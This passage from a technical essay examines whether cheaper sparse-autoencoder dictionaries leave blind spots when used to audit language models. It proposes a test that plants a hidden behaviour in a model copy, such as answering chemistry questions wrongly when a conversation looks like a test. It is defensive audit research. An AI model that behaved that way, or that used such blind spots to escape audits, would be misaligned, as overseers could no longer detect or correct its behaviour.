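In this case, the model's actions had left a written record, which people found through an unrelated task. If a dictionary leaves out a feature, the audit's records would contain no latent for it. Unless the feature affected the model's behaviour in an obvious way, nobody would have a reason to look again.

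Even if a model later did something dangerous, its developer might not trace the failed audit to the dictionary. The dictionary might have lacked the feature, the auditor might have misread a latent or used text that never activated the feature, or the model might have changed since the snapshot. Telling these explanations apart requires the old version of the model, the SAE and the transcripts, which outsiders rarely have. Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer took one of the shortcuts unless they know how it trained its dictionary.

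Using several tools makes an audit safer, but it can also hide a weakness in one of them. If a behavioural test catches a problem that the SAE missed, the audit succeeds, and the developer may never check whether the SAE had a latent for that problem. If every tool misses the problem, the developer won't know there is a failure to report.

To show that a cheaper dictionary caused an audit to fail, researchers would have to train a fuller one on the same version of the model and run both on the same transcripts. They would need to find a latent in the fuller dictionary that fires on the dangerous behaviour, and show that no latent or combination of latents in the cheaper one is equivalent. They would also have to retrain the cheaper dictionary with a different random seed, to check that the latent wasn't missing by chance.

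## How can an auditor save compute and still find what is missing?

An auditor can keep a separate, wide dictionary at every layer, choose a design that takes less compute to train, and use some of the saved compute to look for blind spots. Researchers have judged such designs mostly by average scores, so there is little evidence about how well they find rare features. The basic check is to train full dictionaries at a few layers for comparison. In a 24-layer model with nine shared dictionaries, doing this at three layers would use a fifth of the saved compute.

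### Using one part of the dictionary at a time

An ordinary SAE computes a score for every latent on every token, although it then sets nearly all of them to zero. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid most of this work by dividing the dictionary among several small SAEs, or experts:

1. A router, which is a small linear layer, reads the activation and gives each expert a probability.
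2. Only the most probable expert processes the activation, using the TopK rule.
3. The Switch SAE multiplies that expert's output by its probability, so that training can adjust the router too.
4. An extra term in the loss encourages the router to send each expert about the same number of activations.

With d dimensions, n latents and E experts, the number of weights in use on each token falls from 2dn to

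2dn/E + dE

where dE is the router's share. Mudide and colleagues treat the router as negligible and report up to 128 times fewer operations with 128 experts. Their SAEs for GPT-2 small had 24,576 latents, and at that size, counting the router lowers the figure to 96 times.

Switch SAEs lose little accuracy on the residual stream. With eight experts and the same total number of latents, explained variance fell from 0.989 to 0.987 at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and from 0.961 to 0.955 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The reconstruction error therefore rose by 15% to 18%, only slightly more than the 9% to 16% that sharing a dictionary between layers added on the Pythia models. Switch SAEs did worse on attention outputs, where the share of predictive performance preserved at layer 8 of GPT-2 small fell from 0.938 to 0.848.

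Some of the loss comes from duplication. If text about a concept goes to several experts, each expert needs its own latent for that concept. Between 5% and 10% of the experts' latents had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, while an ordinary TopK SAE had none.

Mudide and colleagues did not test rare features, but the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that a rare feature's chance of getting a latent depends heavily on the router. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents split into 16 experts of 4,096 each, the router might send every token with a certain rare feature to the same expert. The feature would then be 16 times as common in that expert's training data, which makes up for the expert's smaller dictionary. If the router instead spreads those tokens evenly, each expert sees the feature only as often as it appears in the whole text, so it would need to appear about once in 4,096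 tokens, rather than once in 65,536, to have an even chance of getting a latent. Before relying on such a dictionary, an auditor could check where the router sends the tokens from a few relevant conversations.

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) argues that Switch SAEs are limited because their experts specialise too little and learn the same features. Its design sends each activation to at least two experts and keeps the highest-scoring latents among them, which loses some of the compute savings.

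### Building latents from shared parts

Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce the encoder's work by making each latent out of two simpler scores. Their KronSAE divides the dictionary into groups, or heads. In a head with four "base" scores u₁ to u₄ and four "extension" scores v₁ to v₄, every pair makes one latent:

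zᵢⱼ = √(uᵢvⱼ) if both scores are positive, and 0 otherwise

The head has 16 latents but only eight encoder directions, so encoding takes half the usual compute. Each latent still has its own decoder direction. The SAE then keeps the k latents with the highest activations across all the heads.

One base score on Gemma 2 2B responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual topics. Pairing it with an extension for regions and places produced a latent for geographical directions, while pairing it with an extension for spiritual concepts produced a latent for spirituality and consciousness. The pairs were easier to describe than the scores they came from.

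Kurochkin and colleagues cut the encoder's arithmetic by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance. If the software skips inactive latents in the decoder, the encoder accounts for most of the computation, so T, the compute needed to train one SAE, falls by nearly as much as the encoder's arithmetic. Otherwise, T falls by about half as much.

KronSAEs also had less absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs, and their latents fired less often and on a narrower range of tokens. This is encouraging for specific concepts, but it doesn't show how many concepts are missing. The design might make rare ones harder to learn, because several latents share each base or extension score. Training can't adjust the encoder for a rare latent without also changing it for more common latents in the same head. The results also depend on the activation rule. With 32 active latents, the Kronecker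 encoder slightly improved explained variance for TopK but lowered it from 0.813 to 0.790 for JumpReLU.

### Giving each latent fewer weights

Expander SAEs, from July 2026, keep all the latents but give each one very few weights. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, trains them as follows:

1. For each latent, pick a few of the model's dimensions at random, such as 7 out of 2,048.
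2. Fix the latent's weights on all other dimensions at zero.
3. Train the remaining weights, using the same ones in the encoder and the decoder, and scale each latent's direction to length 1.
4. Keep the k highest latents on each token.

The name comes from expander graphs, in which any small set of points connects to many different neighbours. Here, any small set of latents should cover many dimensions, which makes it easier to tell which latents produced an activation. Mendoza-Smith proves that if the latents overlap little enough and each spreads its weight evenly, only one set of k latents can explain an activation exactly. The trained SAEs are far from meeting these conditions, so the proof supports the idea behind the design but doesn't guarantee the results. Choosing each latent's dimensions at random does seem to help. On Pythia-70M, with 200 weights per latent, 0.7% of latents were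 dead with random choice, compared with 6.2% when large groups of latents used identical dimensions.

On Qwen2.5-3B, a dictionary of 16,384 latents normally has 33.6 million decoder weights. Using only seven weights per latent reduces that to 114,688, which is 293 times fewer. This saves storage but not necessarily time. On Pythia-70M, the expander's encoder processed 1.8 million tokens per second, while an ordinary SAE's encoder processed 2.2 million on the same hardware.

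The loss is larger than the headline figure suggests. Mendoza-Smith reports that the smallest Qwen version retains 84% of the ordinary SAE's score for preserving predictions, but that score compares the damage with the effect of setting the whole activation to zero. Converting the scores for layer 12 back to cross-entropy gives these results, compared with about 2.3 for the unmodified model:

| Dictionary | Latents | Cross-entropy |
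|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16,384 | 2.5 |
| Expander, 7 weights per latent | 16,384 | 4.6 |
| Expander, 30 weights per latent | 16,384 | 3.7 |
| Ordinary, as many weights as the 30-weight expander | 240 | 3.6 |
| Expander, 102 weights per latent | 16,384 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary, as many weights as the 102-weight expander | 816 | 3.0 |

An ordinary SAE with 240 latents preserved predictions slightly better than an expander with 16,384. The same was true on Llama 3.2 1B, but on Pythia-70M the expanders preserved them better. By the frequency rule, a dictionary with 240 latents would have an even chance of including a concept that appears about once in 240 tokens, and a lower chance of including a rarer one. A wide expander might include much rarer concepts, but including them would hardly change cross-entropy.

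These expanders can't settle the question, because Mendoza-Smith trained them on only 200,000 tokens. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens has an 82% chance of not appearing in that text. The paper also compares the latents of expanders and ordinary SAEs on Pythia-70M. With seven weights per latent, more than 80% of the expander's latents had no close match in an ordinary SAE, compared with 68% between two ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds. But the unmatched latents typically fired on about 0.8% of tokens, so they were not rare. The expander's latents may also be harder to understand. Two language models rated 25 latents from each SAE for coherence, and the average was 2.8 out of 5 for the expander and 3.6 for the ordinary SAE.

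Part of the expander's loss comes from how it chooses latents. Mendoza-Smith also tried orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds the best latent, recalculates what remains unexplained and repeats. With 30 weights per latent, the method roughly matched the 240-latent SAE on Qwen and Llama. Matching pursuit was 135 times slower than the encoder in a test on Pythia-70M, so an auditor could use it on a few suspicious transcripts but probably not for monitoring.

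### Testing on data with known features

Features that an SAE design misses when it uses less compute are easier to find on artificial data such as SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build each 768-dimensional activation from about 34 of 16,384 features. They set the features' firing rates between 0.05% and 40%. About two-thirds of the features form hierarchies. A feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only when its parent, "dog", does, and features with the same parent never fire together. Random correlations also link features, but more loosely.

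The benchmark uses F1 to score how well each latent detects the feature closest to its direction. The Matryoshka SAE did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. So even when every feature is a direction, SAEs leave out or confuse information that a probe can find.

Choosing by explained variance would again have led to the wrong design. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations poorly, while SAEs that select latents by matching pursuit reconstructed them best but recovered features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more variance but recovered the features less well. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a similar method, so its better scores on expander SAEs don't show that it picks the right latents.

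*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that an SAE with the recommended 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features and leaves out the other 12,288. A wider SAE won't necessarily find the rest, as Korznikov and colleagues showed on their own artificial data.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* explains part of this. Training seldom corrects a latent that rarely fires. Under plain gradient descent, a feature that fires on 0.05% of samples takes at least 800 times as long to learn as one that fires on 40%, if both start equally far from the right direction. Training with Adam narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The paper's method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to compensate for how rarely a latent fires.

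BeFOND also needs much less training text. With 524,288 latents on Gemma 2 2B, it matched Google's SAEs on a probing test after training on 6 million tokens, compared with Google's 8 billion. However, it uses more compute per token because it takes several steps to choose the latents. A concept that occurs once per million tokens would also appear only about six times in that training text. On the same probing test, widening two standard designs from 16,384 to 524,288 latents raised average accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points. The extra latents may represent rarer concepts that the test doesn't include.

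Auditors can probably use SynthSAEBench to rule out SAE designs for real models. The benchmark reproduces several patterns from real models, including the advantage of probes over SAEs and the good latents of Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test, since a design that fails when every feature is a straight line is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is much weaker evidence that a design will work, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, and the benchmark has no curved features. Its rarest feature is also about 500 times as common as one that appears once in a million tokens.

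Researchers can change these settings. The generator makes about 300,000 samples per second on one processor, so it could make a billion in less than an hour. A feature that fires once in a million samples would fire about 1,000 times in that set. To test a dictionary shared across layers, researchers could generate several artificial layers and include some features in only one of them.

### A proposed test for real models

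No published study seems to have tested a cheap dictionary for blind spots in all the ways an auditor would need. The following protocol is a proposal, although researchers have tried some of its parts separately:

1. Train full dictionaries at a few layers as a reference.
2. At each of those layers, sort the reference latents by how often they fire, and look for a counterpart to each in the cheap dictionary.
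3. Plant a rare behaviour at a known layer in a copy of the model, and check whether each kind of dictionary has a latent for it.
4. Train probes on the reconstruction errors of both dictionaries.
5. Do all this with the fine-tuned model under audit, not its base model, and use text like the text it will see in use.

If a compute-saving dictionary has serious gaps at 6 of a model's 24 layers, three reference layers chosen at random would miss all six about 40% of the time. It would be better to pick the layers where the dictionary is most likely to fail. For a Group-SAE, those are probably the last layers of the largest groups.

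Step 2 also needs a second reference dictionary with a different random seed, to show how much mismatch is normal. Suppose that a reference has 10,000 latents and the comparison gives these invented results:

| Latents in the reference | Found in the cheap dictionary | Found in the second reference |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 more common | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 rarest | 10% | 40% |
| All 10,000 | 55% | 58% |

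The lower-compute dictionary has lost most of the rare latents that a second full dictionary would find, even though the overall gap is only three percentage points. The comparison takes a lot of text, because a latent that fires once in a million tokens takes about 100 million tokens to fire 100 times. With a shared dictionary, the auditor should first subtract each layer's own average activation. When a latent has no counterpart, adding a few latents to the lower-compute dictionary and training it further, as in the test for hedging, could show whether the missing concept had leaked into other latents.

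For step 3, researchers could fine-tune only one layer of the copy and freeze the rest. Activations before that layer would stay the same on any given text, so the new behaviour would have to begin in that layer. They might train the model to answer chemistry questions wrongly when a conversation looks like a test. They could then mix such conversations into the dictionaries' training text at different rates to find how rare the behaviour must be before each dictionary misses it. Someone who doesn't know the behaviour should search for it, since a latent helps little if nobody recognises it. Auditing games already use planted behaviours, but they compare auditors and tools rather than two dictionaries for the same model.

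The probes in step 4 help explain a failure. If a probe finds the behaviour in the original activations but not in the compute-saving dictionary's reconstruction, the dictionary has lost the information. If a probe finds it in the reconstruction but no single latent tracks it, the information is spread over several latents. If the behaviour is much easier to find in the compute-saving dictionary's error than in the reference dictionary's error, the compute-saving method is probably the cause. The test prompts should differ from those used to train the probes, since reusing the training prompts can hide a loss.

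As step 5 implies, the results apply only to the model version tested, so they may no longer hold if the developer trains it further after the audit. Even a perfect result would show only that the lower-compute dictionary finds about as much as a full one.

### What the test would cost

Ghilardi and colleagues divided Pythia-410M's 24 layers into nine groups, with one shared SAE per group, and reported a compute saving of 53.3%. If T is the compute needed to train one SAE, this saving implies that A, the compute needed to run the model and collect activations, is about 4T. A separate SAE for every layer then takes 4T + 24T = 28T, and nine shared ones take 4T + 9T = 13T, a saving of 15T.

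Three full reference dictionaries add 3T but need no extra pass through the model. The total is 16T, so the auditor still saves 12T, or 80% of the original saving. This share doesn't depend on A, because every option includes it once. The more demanding checks cost more:

| Dictionaries trained | Total | Share of the saving that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nine shared | 13T | 100% |
| Plus three full references | 16T | 80% |
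| Plus a second seed for each reference | 19T | 60% |
| Plus a planted behaviour in a copy of the model | 25T | 20% |

The last row takes a lot of compute because the copy needs its own pass through the text, as well as one shared and one full dictionary. With much wider dictionaries, A would be small compared with T, and close to half of the saving would remain. The table leaves out labelling latents and running the checks. It also leaves out the separate SAE that Ghilardi and colleagues needed for the last layer, which would add T to every row. A developer might not need to repeat the whole protocol for every model, but it should at least repeat the reference comparison after any substantial fine-tuning.

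Switch SAEs could leave more compute for testing. With eight experts, each would take about T/8 to train, so a separate one for every layer would bring the total to 4T + 24T/8 = 7T. Adding three references, their second seeds and the planted behaviour would raise it to about 18T, 35% less than using full dictionaries at every layer. These figures are for arithmetic, not running time, and they hold only if Switch SAEs work as well on other models as on GPT-2. Each layer would also keep its own dictionary, so a feature found at only one layer would not compete with features from neighbouring layers.
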